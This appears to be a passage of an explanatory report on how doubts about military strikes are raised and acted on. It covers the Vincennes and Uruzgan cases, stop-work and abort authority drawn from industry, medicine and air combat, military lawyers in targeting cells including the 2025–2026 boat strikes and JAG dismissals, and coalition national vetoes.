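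Expecting an attack was reasonable because Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, intelligence officers had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had struck the USS Stark the previous year. But of the 16 considerations that Rogers recalled, several made an attack more likely in general and did not help determine whether this aircraft was an airliner. The two that would have helped most, reports of a military transponder code and a descent, were false.

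Special Forces in Uruzgan could use "anticipatory self-defense", which let them strike before anyone attacked, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). A prediction of an attack could therefore be enough to justify a strike.

The drone crew also seems to have wanted to strike. The sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet" target, and one of the screeners told McHale that the crew's desire to engage got in the way of its judgment. Expectation and desire pushed the crew in the same direction, and there is no good way to tell their effects apart using the transcript.

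### What the inquiries recommended

Fogarty found no negligence aboard the Vincennes and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report of a dive was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, because a climbing aircraft could still attack. Crist thought the report might have been pivotal.

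After the shootdown, Crowe told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted him. In his review of those findings, Crowe supported a stronger role for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defense and wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the assessment just before firing. He also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist suggested testing crews under stress and ordered a correction to the directive that labeled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. Neither proposed a rule for what a subordinate should do when a superior acknowledges a warning but proceeds anyway.

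The inquiry faulted the air-defense adviser, Commander Lustig, for not verifying what he told Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of the one administrative censure Crist had reported.

McHale was harsher, blaming the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and command posts that failed to tell the ground commander that the vehicles were not a threat, CTV News reported. He recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it implied that every adult man was a fighter, and General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, agreed over the objections of senior Special Forces officers. McHale also criticized how the team requested air support. It had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews thought the troops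 were already under attack. The Army later warned in its guidance that words such as "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent. McChrystal issued reprimands, and two junior officers received letters of admonishment, according to Stars and Stripes.

### Would a challenge rule have helped?

Under a two-challenge rule, the officer on the Vincennes would have had to speak again when Rogers only raised his hand. He could have said, "Possible airliner, and it's climbing. Check the altitude before firing." The adviser could have checked in a few seconds, so the rule would probably have exposed the false report of a dive. It is less likely to have saved the airliner, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was coming straight at him from an airfield used by fighters and had not answered his warnings.

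A rule that rewarded only persistence could even have made things worse. The most assertive person in the room was the petty officer who reported the dive. He spoke clearly, repeated himself and made sure his superiors heard him, as good assertiveness training would have taught him to do. Crowe's proposal to confirm critical reports before firing would have checked the petty officer's claim as well as the other officer's doubt.

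A challenge rule would have had a better chance of working in Uruzgan, because more than an hour remained after the lead screener's two messages. A rule like the one hospitals use would have required her to take her concern up the chain of command once the crew had dismissed both, and she had a chat link to the command post in Kandahar. Her first attempt would have reached the passive night captain, but his replacement took over at 07:35, saw for himself that the vehicles were moving away, and fetched the lawyer.

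Even then, Kandahar would have had trouble reaching the ground commander, whose team probably kept its satellite radio off to save the batteries. The usual method was to send the Predator crew a chat message and have them ask him to turn on his satellite phone.

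## Authority to stop the work

In Uruzgan, the lead screener's doubt had to pass through the drone crew to reach the officer who could hold fire, and the crew did not pass it on. Some factories, oil rigs and hospitals avoid this problem by letting the person with the doubt stop the work first and explain afterwards.

Halt authority is the right to stop the work immediately for everyone until someone with more authority decides whether to resume. It differs from a challenge, which changes nothing unless the listener agrees with it, even where a two-challenge rule requires him to respond. It also differs from a veto, which settles the matter, as when a coalition member uses a red card to keep its aircraft out of a strike.

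The objector may therefore still have to persuade a superior after halting the strike. In the earlier calculation, halt authority raised the share of wrong strikes stopped from 33 to 51 percent, but that assumed nobody would restart a halted strike. If the commander permanently cancels only 80 percent of the wrong strikes that are halted, the share falls to 41 percent, which is still better than 33 percent. The commander also considers the doubt before the weapon is launched.

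### Toyota's cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault pulls a rope called the andon cord. A lamp lights and a supervisor hurries over, but the line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position at the end of the work cycle, according to a company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). If they fix the fault before then, the supervisor pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. Lean Blog (2026), citing a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, reports that they have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds and that most problems are fixed without stopping the line.

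A worker who pulls the andon cord can't stop the line instantly, but doesn't need anyone's permission for it to stop. If nobody comes, or the supervisor can't solve the problem, the line stops at a fixed position. People often describe the cord as a right to stop the line. A reader's comment on Toyota UK's *Andon* points out that the page does too, while Toyota's Kentucky plant calls the cord an alert, and both descriptions are partly right. In a strike cell, by contrast, a typed doubt that nobody answers usually doesn't hold up the strike.

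Stopping also causes fairly little disruption. Stocks of parts between sections let the rest of the factory keep running, as Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) explains, and a team leader arrives within seconds.

The cord would not work everywhere. Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* predicts that a Toyota worker who moved to another company might never pull a cord again after being yelled at once for stopping the line. Workers also give up if they pull the cord and nothing changes. Airline crews also said they kept quiet because they were afraid or thought speaking up would be futile.

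### Stop-work authority and the Deepwater Horizon

Offshore oil workers in the United States have a more immediate right, known as stop-work authority. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, operators must let all personnel, including contractors, stop work without fear of reprisal when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job then makes sure it stops safely, because a half-finished operation can also be dangerous.

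Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed or never existed, and someone must write that decision down. Everyone on the facility must know who holds this authority at any moment. A similar rule would have helped in Uruzgan, where the command post and the ground commander were following different plans.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added these requirements three years after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. But the drilling crew worked for Transocean, the rig's owner, whose staff already had the authority to stop work at the time of the explosion, according to BTW Media.

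On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to leave a well it had drilled for BP. It ran a negative pressure test to find out whether the cement had sealed the well (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016). Heavy drilling mud normally holds back the oil and gas. For the test, the crew replaces some of the mud with lighter fluid and closes a valve assembly on the sea floor, so that the fluid above the valves no longer presses on the bottom of the well. If oil or gas then flows in, the seal has failed.

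The seal had failed, and the test results were abnormal. *BP could have prevented blowout* (2011) reports that a presidential commission's chief counsel concluded that BP's supervisors on the rig accepted "facially implausible explanations" for those results. The supervisors also did not consult a knowledgeable BP engineer who was visiting the rig, Claims Journal (2011) reported. The crew then had a second chance, but did not notice that the well was flowing until oil and gas had nearly reached the surface. The explosion killed 11 people.

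The findings point mainly to a failure to recognize the danger, though fear of reprisal may have played some part. People saw the odd readings but convinced themselves that the well was sealed, so they saw no reason to use their right to stop work. BP's supervisor also had the final say on the test, so a driller with doubts may have considered the question closed.

The wording of the federal rule might not have helped either. It applies to "imminent" danger, and a crew may not see a puzzling gauge reading that way. A lower threshold would suit such cases better. For example, the job could stop whenever the crew can't explain a test result, and resume only after someone outside the team has looked at it.

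### The surgical time-out

The surgical time-out is a compulsory pause, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. It is part of a checklist that the World Health Organization introduced in 2008. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, list its three parts as a sign-in, a time-out and a sign-out. The time-out comes just before the first cut, when the team stops and confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and where the surgeon will cut. A nurse who suspects it is the wrong knee can say so without interrupting the surgeon, because the surgeon has already stopped.

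In the first large study of the checklist, published in 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of surgical patients after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent after adoption, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve because their death rate was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review, found a similar pattern. Of 18 studies that examined deaths, four found a significant fall and one found a significant rise. Three-quarters of the studies in developing countries found a significant fall, but none of those in developed countries did.

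The review also found most of the research weak. Only four of its 25 studies compared hospitals with and without the checklist over the same period, and many hospitals introduced teamwork training at the same time. The checklist includes reminders, such as those about antibiotics, so even a clear fall in deaths would not show that the pause was responsible. It is reasonable to expect a compulsory pause to help most where people were skipping basic checks, but these studies cannot confirm it.

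### Halts that armed forces already use

In close air support, aircraft attack an enemy close to friendly troops, and a controller clears them to release their weapons. Once a pilot announces the start of an attack run, everyone else on the radio must keep quiet until the controller clears the attack or aborts it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) makes one exception: "anyone can and should call an abort at any time they deem necessary". This applies in combat and to people of any rank.

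The controller must abort if the aircraft is not lined up with the correct target, if friendly troops may be in danger, or if the aircrew's safety requires it. The manual also requires the controller to watch for civilians entering the area, but does not list their presence as a reason for a mandatory abort. A controller who sees a child near the target must therefore decide whether to abort.

An enemy could fake an abort call, so the pilots and the controller can agree on a code letter when the aircraft arrive. To stop the attack, the controller says "abort delta", for example, three times. If they have not agreed on a code, saying "abort" three times is enough. But requiring a code might delay a genuine warning from someone who doesn't know the letter.

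The larger restriction is that "anyone" has to be on the right radio frequency. The screeners and the lawyer in the Uruzgan case were far from the attack, and a right for anyone to call an abort would have done little for them unless the helicopter crews could hear them.

Other military halts belong mainly to training and safety:

| Call | Where it applies | Who may make it | Who decides on resuming |
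|---|---|---|---|
| "Abort" | Close air support, including combat | Anyone on the radio | The controller |
| "Knock it off" | Air combat training | Anyone, for safety | The flight lead, mission commander or exercise director |
| "Cease fire" | Shooting ranges | Anyone who sees an unsafe act | The officer in charge |

In air combat training, the call "knock it off" ends the whole exercise. Under the U.S. Air Force's training rules, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), every aircraft must acknowledge the call, stop maneuvering and move to a safe altitude. Reasons for the call include bad weather, an unexpected aircraft, and loss of situational awareness, when a pilot no longer has a clear picture of what is going on. A pilot can therefore stop a mock battle by admitting confusion, without having to show that anything is wrong. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* teaches students that anyone can make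 the call for safety reasons.

On larger aircraft, any crew member who sees a hazard can call "time out". According to Kadena Air Base's *Don't be afraid to knock it off*, they can also do so in an emergency if they think the aircraft's commander has not considered their opinion. The second rule would suit an analyst whose typed warning has gone unanswered, because the analyst would only need to know that nobody had replied, not that the warning was right.

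Ground crews use these calls too. The Air Force Safety Center's *Knock it off, knock it off* describes an airman who stopped an engine start after seeing fuel leaking from the engine. After a quick clean-up and a replacement part, the crew restarted the aircraft without further delay.

West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* allows anyone who sees an unsafe act to stop all shooting on the range. A machine-gun manual posted by The Black Vault leaves the decision to resume firing to the officer in charge. These rules do not automatically apply in war. The U.S. Army's *Range Safety* (2012) was only advisory for deployed units in combat, though a newer edition appeared in 2025.

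Close air support is unusual because everyone involved has a clear right to stop a real attack. The general targeting manual doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for cancelling an unlawful attack. This difference is odd, because a strike far from friendly troops can usually wait longer than one that soldiers under fire have requested. The likely reason is that a mistake in close air support can kill the soldiers who requested it.

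### When a pause is worth the delay

Toyota's cord for stopping the production line works because a short pause causes little disruption, workers know when to pull it, and someone responds quickly. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew had no clear criterion for stopping work, and nobody asked the engineer who might have explained the readings.

A rough formula shows how the cost of a pause affects the decision. Let p be the chance that the target is wrong, r the chance that a pause would reveal this, H the harm done by a wrong strike, and D the cost of delaying a correct one. A pause prevents p × r × H of harm on average and costs (1 − p) × D, so it is worthwhile if

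p > D / (D + r × H).

A cheap pause lowers D. A quick answer lowers it further, and raises r when time is short. A clear trigger spares people from estimating p while a weapon is about to leave the aircraft. Suppose a wrong strike does 100 units of harm, and take invented values for the rest:

| Situation | Cost of delay (D) | Chance the pause reveals the error (r) | Doubt needed to justify a pause |
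|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a building | 1 | 80% | About 1% |
| Fleeting target | 10 | 30% | 25% |
| Troops under fire | 50 | 30% | About 63% |

Even a slight doubt is enough to pause a planned strike on a building, because the building will still be there tomorrow. Turning back may, however, waste fuel or disrupt other attacks timed to coincide with the strike. The trigger can be fairly clear, such as any visible difference between the building and its description in the target folder. The force would need to arrange for someone to resolve the doubt. If one in 50 of the 2,000 targets reported for the first 96 hours of the Iran war had prompted a pause, someone would have had to settle a case about every two and a half hours, which one duty officer on each shift could probably manage. That officer would need fresh evidence, because rereading the target folder would not reveal an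 error in it.

Pausing to check is harder with a fleeting target, such as a missile launcher that may drive away in the meantime. A compromise based on Toyota's fixed-position stop could let the aircraft keep approaching while someone looks into the doubt, and the crew would fire only if an answer arrived before the release point. That point may come early, because close air support aircraft at medium altitude can release weapons more than four nautical miles from the target. However, crews sometimes plan in advance where to steer a weapon if they abort after launch.

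Some targets are also less fleeting than they seem. For most of the time that the cell in Kabul followed Ahmadi's car, it could have stopped to question its theory without losing sight of him. Pausing became risky only near the end, when the people watching thought a bomber might be about to leave for the airport.

When troops are under fire, delay can kill them. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed Afghan soldiers and their American advisers in Ganjgal, a village in eastern Afghanistan. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but the nearby command post refused or delayed much of it, and five Americans died. Military investigators blamed the absence of senior leaders from the command post and their poor grasp of the battle. The delay came from slow approval, but an order to halt fire support would have affected the soldiers in the same way.

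The 63 percent in the table compares only the harm that waiting might cause with the harm it might prevent. The laws of war restrict the decision regardless of the result, so the figure does not permit firing on people who are more likely than not to be civilians. It also applies only if the troops are in immediate danger. If the vehicles in Uruzgan were as far from reaching the troops as one of the helicopter pilots thought, that case belonged much nearer the top of the table than the bottom, and pausing to search the vehicles would have done little harm.

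## Military lawyers in targeting cells

Captain Brad Cowan, the lawyer at the Kandahar command post during the Uruzgan operation, could advise his commander but had no power to stop an attack. The commander listened to him, but too late to save the people in the convoy.

Cowan was practicing operational law, the part of military legal work that concerns combat rather than courts-martial, contracts or soldiers' wills. American military lawyers are called judge advocates, or JAGs, and the top lawyer in each service is its Judge Advocate General.

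### What the lawyer does

For a planned strike, the lawyer reads the target folder and answers several questions. Is the target a military objective, meaning that it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage? Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with that advantage? Has the force taken feasible precautions, such as verifying the target or choosing a smaller weapon? Do the rules of engagement allow the strike, and is this commander authorized to approve it? A lawyer in a strike cell answers the same questions aloud while the video is running.

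The treaty basis is Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. As quoted in Dinstein's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021), it requires states to have lawyers available for commanders "at the appropriate level" to consult when necessary. Before the Second World War, states mainly taught their forces the law through manuals, according to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*. The 1949 conventions had no similar article, and *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978) credits Canadian experts with introducing the idea in the early 1970s.

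The article does not require a lawyer to review every strike or a commander to follow legal advice. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but the United States accepts this article, and both countries consult lawyers on targeting. So do Britain, Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands, according to ISRF's *Almost divine power* (2021).

An American military lawyer can advise a commander that a strike is unlawful but cannot cancel the mission. The commander can still order the strike and remains responsible for the result, though subordinates have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order.

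### Why a lawyer might make a good challenger

Questioning a target is part of a military lawyer's job but not a sensor operator's. Unlike a devil's advocate, the lawyer must also believe the objection. Supporters of the lawyer's role add that professional rules require lawyers to be honest, that senior lawyers outside the commander's staff can back up a junior one, and that a commander who ignores written advice creates evidence against himself.

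American judge advocates must by statute give commanders independent legal advice, as Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* explains. Their client is normally the service rather than the commander, although commanders tend to think of the lawyer as theirs. The Army's rules require lawyers to be candid and allow them to raise moral as well as legal considerations. The article argues that a lawyer with substantial misgivings may not stay silent just because another lawyer has approved the mission.

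The same rules are less helpful after the lawyer has given advice. They forbid assisting conduct that the lawyer "knows" is criminal, and a lawyer who is unsure, or who hears that officials in Washington have settled the question, can hardly claim to know. A lawyer who reasonably believes a mission is criminal may ask to withdraw, but the Army can order the lawyer to continue. A junior lawyer does not break the rules by following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. The Navy requires the supervisor to give that answer in writing.

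Military lawyers' reporting lines vary by country. According to the ICRC, states may place the lawyer under the commander alone or under both the commander and the defense ministry's legal department. In Israel, the Military Advocate General serves under the chief of staff but does not take orders from him on questions of law. American judge advocates work on the commander's staff, and the law lets a command's senior lawyer communicate directly with counterparts at higher headquarters and with the service's top lawyer.

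Lawyers can take disagreements through this channel, but doing so takes time. Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* that institutional impediments keep lawyers in tactical units from guarding against misuse of the military. Faster targeting makes their position harder still. ISRF notes that work that once took weeks or months can in theory take minutes, leaving no real time for second opinions.

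### Lawyers who make strikes possible

The geographer Craig Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and others with targeting experience for his book *The War Lawyers*, as he describes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*. ISRF's *New book* (2021) summarizes his argument that lawyers in the United States and Israel restrain violence but also enable it, legitimize it and sometimes extend it. He contends that legal ideas passing between the two countries have widened the range of targets considered legitimate.

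The same legal advice can limit the harm from a strike or make a strike possible, depending on what the commander would otherwise have done. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a weapons workshop beside a bakery at noon. The lawyer says the civilian deaths would be excessive, but that a smaller bomb at three in the morning would be lawful. If the commander would otherwise have bombed at noon, the advice saves the bakery's customers. If he would otherwise have dropped the idea, the advice makes the strike possible, and the night watchman may die as a result.

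Counting the strikes that lawyers reject therefore cannot settle the argument, because one would need to know what commanders would have done without the lawyers, and interviews with the participants can only suggest an answer. A review of *The War Lawyers* in *Society and Space* objects that Jones says law both constrains and enables, yet depicts a law that almost exclusively enables. But his thesis does weaken the view that lawyers are opponents of the strike. Much of their job is finding a lawful way to do what the commander wants, so a lawyer who is good at it may seldom have to reject a strike.

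Legal approval may also discourage others from objecting. An analyst with a doubt about the target may hear that the lawyer has cleared it and conclude that someone has checked the facts, when the lawyer has only applied the law to them.

### The dismissals of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, as President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for nominations to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He removed Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reports that the Navy's top lawyer had already left in late 2024 and that Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds, who was filling in, stayed in the role, though many accounts state that Hegseth fired all three.

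Hegseth told reporters the lawyers were not "well-suited" to advise when lawful orders are given, according to the Associated Press. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes an interview in which he said he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and do not try to be roadblocks. A defense secretary answers to an elected president and has a fair claim to advisers he trusts. Overcautious advice can also lead to deaths if it delays support for troops under fire. But in the remarks these outlets quote, Hegseth gave no example of a lawful order that either general had obstructed.

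Critics objected that he had treated a nonpartisan post as a political one. *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025) points out that service lawyers, unlike politically appointed ones, do not expect to be replaced when the presidency changes hands.

The dismissals probably changed how risky junior lawyers think it is to object and how likely they think they are to be heeded, although no targeting rule changed and neither general sat in a strike cell. The senior lawyers who are supposed to back up junior lawyers now have reason to worry about being fired too. Nobody has measured whether lawyers have objected less since then, and measuring it would be hard because most of their advice is secret.

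### The objection to the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people in the first of many such strikes. The senior lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Latin America, had reportedly objected in August, warning that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the service members involved to legal liability. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes* cites NBC for this account, whose sources identified the lawyer as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher. Higher officials reportedly ignored him.

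The Pentagon disputes this account. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that any Pentagon lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised legal concerns "to any attorneys in the chain of command". Read literally, his denial covers only concerns raised with other lawyers, so a lawyer could still have warned a commander directly.

The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it has designated as terrorist organizations, and that the strikes defend Americans and other nations. Charles Young, a former acting general counsel of the Pentagon, told a Senate committee that lawyers from several departments had worked out the legal justification together. He said the Joint Chiefs chairman's uniformed lawyers took part, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. An anonymous official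 told the Washington Post that nobody on the interagency legal panel had dissented. According to Just Security, the same story reported that government lawyers who raised concerns later lost their positions.

Many outside experts reject the premise that an armed conflict exists. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the attacks extrajudicial executions. A law professor quoted by Defense One said that neither domestic nor international law authorizes killing people for allegedly transporting drugs.

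If NBC's sources are right, Meagher raised the problem weeks before the first strike. A more senior legal opinion may explain why the strikes went ahead anyway. James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court, said he feared that the administration had asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to override the military lawyers, according to Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes* (2025). The executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding. The office did write an opinion approving the strikes, and reportedly found that the troops involved would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

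That finding weakens the argument that commanders are afraid to ignore written advice. A commander with a warning from his own lawyer and a clearance from the Justice Department can point to the clearance. He still faces some risk, because a later administration may disagree. In *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026), a retired judge advocate already considers whom such an administration might prosecute. But a possible later trial is a weak deterrent for an officer who could lose his command this month.

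The second attack of 2 September fits Jones's thesis more closely. The first had left two men clinging to the wreck. Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander, consulted Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, before ordering the attack that killed them, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). By a lawmaker's account of his classified testimony, Bradley said that Hamaguchi had judged a second strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected. NextShark's *Military lawyer’s role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny* cites The Intercept for the lawmaker's account.

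The episode lasted about 45 minutes, so there was time to object. There may also have been many lawyers, since a speaker quoted in Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* put the number watching in the dozens. Yet the laws of war forbid attacking the shipwrecked, and Steven Lepper, formerly the Air Force's second-ranking lawyer, called the strike a violation in Bennett and Sagalyn's (2025) interview, *That 2nd strike was a violation of the laws of war*. If Bradley's account is accurate, the lawyer's answer gave him support for the strike and may have reassured anyone else who was uneasy.

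The US campaign against alleged drug boats had killed at least 196 people by May 2026, when the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the strikes had followed the standard targeting process. The review will not examine whether the strikes were legal, according to *US military struck alleged drug boat in the eastern Pacific* (Attack of the Fanboy, relaying the Associated Press). Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that another strike on 30 November killed six.

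### Changes to the lawyers' work in 2026

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered each service to review how it divides legal work between uniformed lawyers and the civilian general counsels. He allowed 45 days for the review and six months for the changes, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). He argued that legal offices had become bloated and had pulled judge advocates away from "advising commanders in the fight" (Deseret News, *Hegseth*). Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) reports that uniformed lawyers should concentrate on subjects such as military justice and the law of armed conflict. If carried out as described, the plan could put more lawyers in targeting cells.

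Current and former military lawyers feared that Hegseth would instead gut legal oversight, according to Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026). The administration has also sent uniformed lawyers to work as immigration judges and federal prosecutors, which takes them away from advising commanders in combat and is one reason to doubt the stated aim. A Senate measure would require an investigation into how the administration used roughly 600 of them, according to Ioanes's *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026). Novelly's *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (2026) reports that House Republicans removed a provision that would have limited such assignments.

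In May, Hegseth set up a panel to review the whole military legal system. It reports to him, unlike the independent panel he had disbanded, which reported to Congress. A National Guard lawyer interviewed for Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) agreed that parts of the system need reform, but his examples were slow discharge reviews and too few resources for defense counsel. Lepper told the same outlet that Hegseth had offered no evidence of lawyers slowing battlefield decisions.

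Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced his retirement in July, nearly a year early. Some officers saw this as part of a pattern, but Widmar told Rutledge (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, 2026) that he wanted to live with his family again after two years apart.

In September the Air Force's new top lawyer, Major General Christopher Eason, rescinded 55 years of his predecessors' legal opinions. The Air Force said many relied on obsolete rules, according to *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026). The effect on targeting is probably small, because the opinions covered matters such as promotions, discharges and records requests, and people familiar with them told Savage they had never bound future cases. But lawyers received mixed instructions, since they may use the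 old opinions as persuasive authority under the press statement but may not rely on them when advising commanders under the internal message.

### A lawful folder and the wrong house

Even a fearless lawyer with a receptive commander depends on facts that other people supply. In a hypothetical strike on a house where an enemy commander is believed to live, the target folder looks complete and the lawyer advises that the strike is lawful. But the house was identified by tracking a phone that the enemy commander sold months ago, and the buyer's family lives there.

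| In the folder | In reality | Question that might expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports place the commander in the house | Both rely on the phone he sold | Do the reports share a source? |
| The house is not on the no-strike list | A clinic opened there last month | When did someone last check the building's use? |
| Two hours of video show only men | The children were at school | What time of day was it? |

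A lawyer can give legally correct advice and still approve a strike that kills a family. Commanders are judged legally on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime. A target folder based on outdated data, as at Minab, can look the same as a sound one.

Phone data is a particular risk because a lawyer cannot tell from a target folder who is holding the phone. Reprieve (2022), a group that campaigns against drone strikes, quotes a former drone pilot who said crews targeted phones hoping the right person was holding them.

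But the lawyer has a legal reason to ask. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so whether two reports share a source is a legal question as well as an intelligence one. The answer can matter a great deal. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the commander lived in the house before either report arrived, which is odds of 0.25 to 1, and that each report is four times as likely if he does. With independent reports, the odds become

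0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

If both reports rely on the same phone, they count only once:

0.25 × 4 = 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

A single question about where the reports came from has reduced a strong case to about even odds, without any disagreement about the law. Asking it helps only if someone can trace the reports in time, which is more likely when the target is a house than when it is a moving car.

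The lawyer can do much less if a superior has told him to take the facts as given. Just Security raises the possibility that this happened in the boat strikes, and the Justice Department's opinion reportedly rested entirely on the president's assertions. Under the Army's rules, a lawyer working under such limits must tell the client about them, and Just Security recommends doing so in writing.

In the case of the house, the lawyer could write, "Lawful if the commander lives there. Both reports may come from one phone, and nobody has checked." The approval authority would then know which fact the legal opinion depends on and could order a check. A standard warning that the lawyer has not verified the intelligence would be much less useful, because it would appear on every folder and commanders would soon stop reading it.

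## National vetoes in coalition air campaigns

A military lawyer who thinks a strike is unlawful can only advise the commander against it. In a coalition, an officer from another country can refuse to let his country's forces take part, and the commander cannot overrule him. This veto is called a red card, after the card used to send off a player in football. The coalition can still carry out the strike with another country's aircraft.

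### Who holds the card and when

Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the official inquiry into a Dutch airstrike in Iraq, often called the Sorgdrager commission, gives one of the fullest public descriptions of how a national veto works. In the campaign against Islamic State (IS), which began in 2014, the commander of the Dutch F-16 detachment in Jordan formally held the Dutch veto, or "red card". He delegated it to officers, all pilots, at the coalition's air operations center in Qatar. They checked proposed strikes against the law of war and the Dutch rules of engagement, and could accept, refuse or ask for a change, such as a different hour. They could accept a strike on their own authority only if the estimated number of civilian deaths was zero. If the estimate was higher, they had to refuse or consult the commander, who could take the question to The Hague.

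The card holder decided on a planned strike before the coalition assigned the target to Dutch aircraft, and he only watched during the mission. In close air support, nobody knows the target in advance, so he judged each request as it came in, and the pilot judged it again from a few kilometers away. In October 2014, a Dutch pilot steered a laser-guided bomb onto empty ground at the last moment because two unidentified vehicles had appeared.

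### Kosovo and Iraq

During NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, objections from individual governments sometimes stopped every ally from bombing a target. The alliance worked by consensus, and the American, British and French governments reviewed the most sensitive targets. French President Jacques Chirac opposed bombing the bridges in Belgrade and later took credit for the ones that survived.

Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, wanted to hit Belgrade hard from the first night. He complained to the Senate that a country flying a small share of the missions could restrict the American pilots who flew most of them. His complaint had merit, because restrictions that prolong a war also lead to deaths. But the United States needed its allies' bases and airspace, and a say over targets was part of what they got in return.

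These objections did not always last. Human Rights Watch reported in 2000 that French doubts had postponed an attack on Serbian state television planned for 12 April. NATO bombed the building on 23 April, killing 16 people. The United States also planned its stealth missions in a channel that its allies could not see. A stealth bomber struck the Chinese embassy, so allied reviewers probably had no chance to question that target.

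In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australia and Britain reviewed the targets for their own aircraft. Both had joined Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined, so their lawyers could reject a target that American lawyers had approved. Britain also reviewed targets for American bombers flying from British bases. Australian press reports from 2004 said the country's Hornet pilots broke off as many as 40 attack runs because what they saw did not match their briefings. Pilots made those decisions in the air, so the figure does not show how often Australia used its red card veto.

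### How often the Dutch refused

Dutch F-16s used weapons about 1,860 times between October 2014 and June 2016. The Sorgdrager commission found no sign in the documents that anyone had played a red card during an attack, but it did find refusals before the attack stage. After consulting The Hague, the Dutch declined to bomb a chlorine plant where the estimate allowed for civilian deaths, and in May 2015 they turned down a target after video showed civilians nearby.

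A country's veto, or "red card", may be useful even if nobody uses it during an attack, because planners who know the country's limits will not offer it targets it would refuse. But vetoes would also go unused if the red card holders lacked the information to object.

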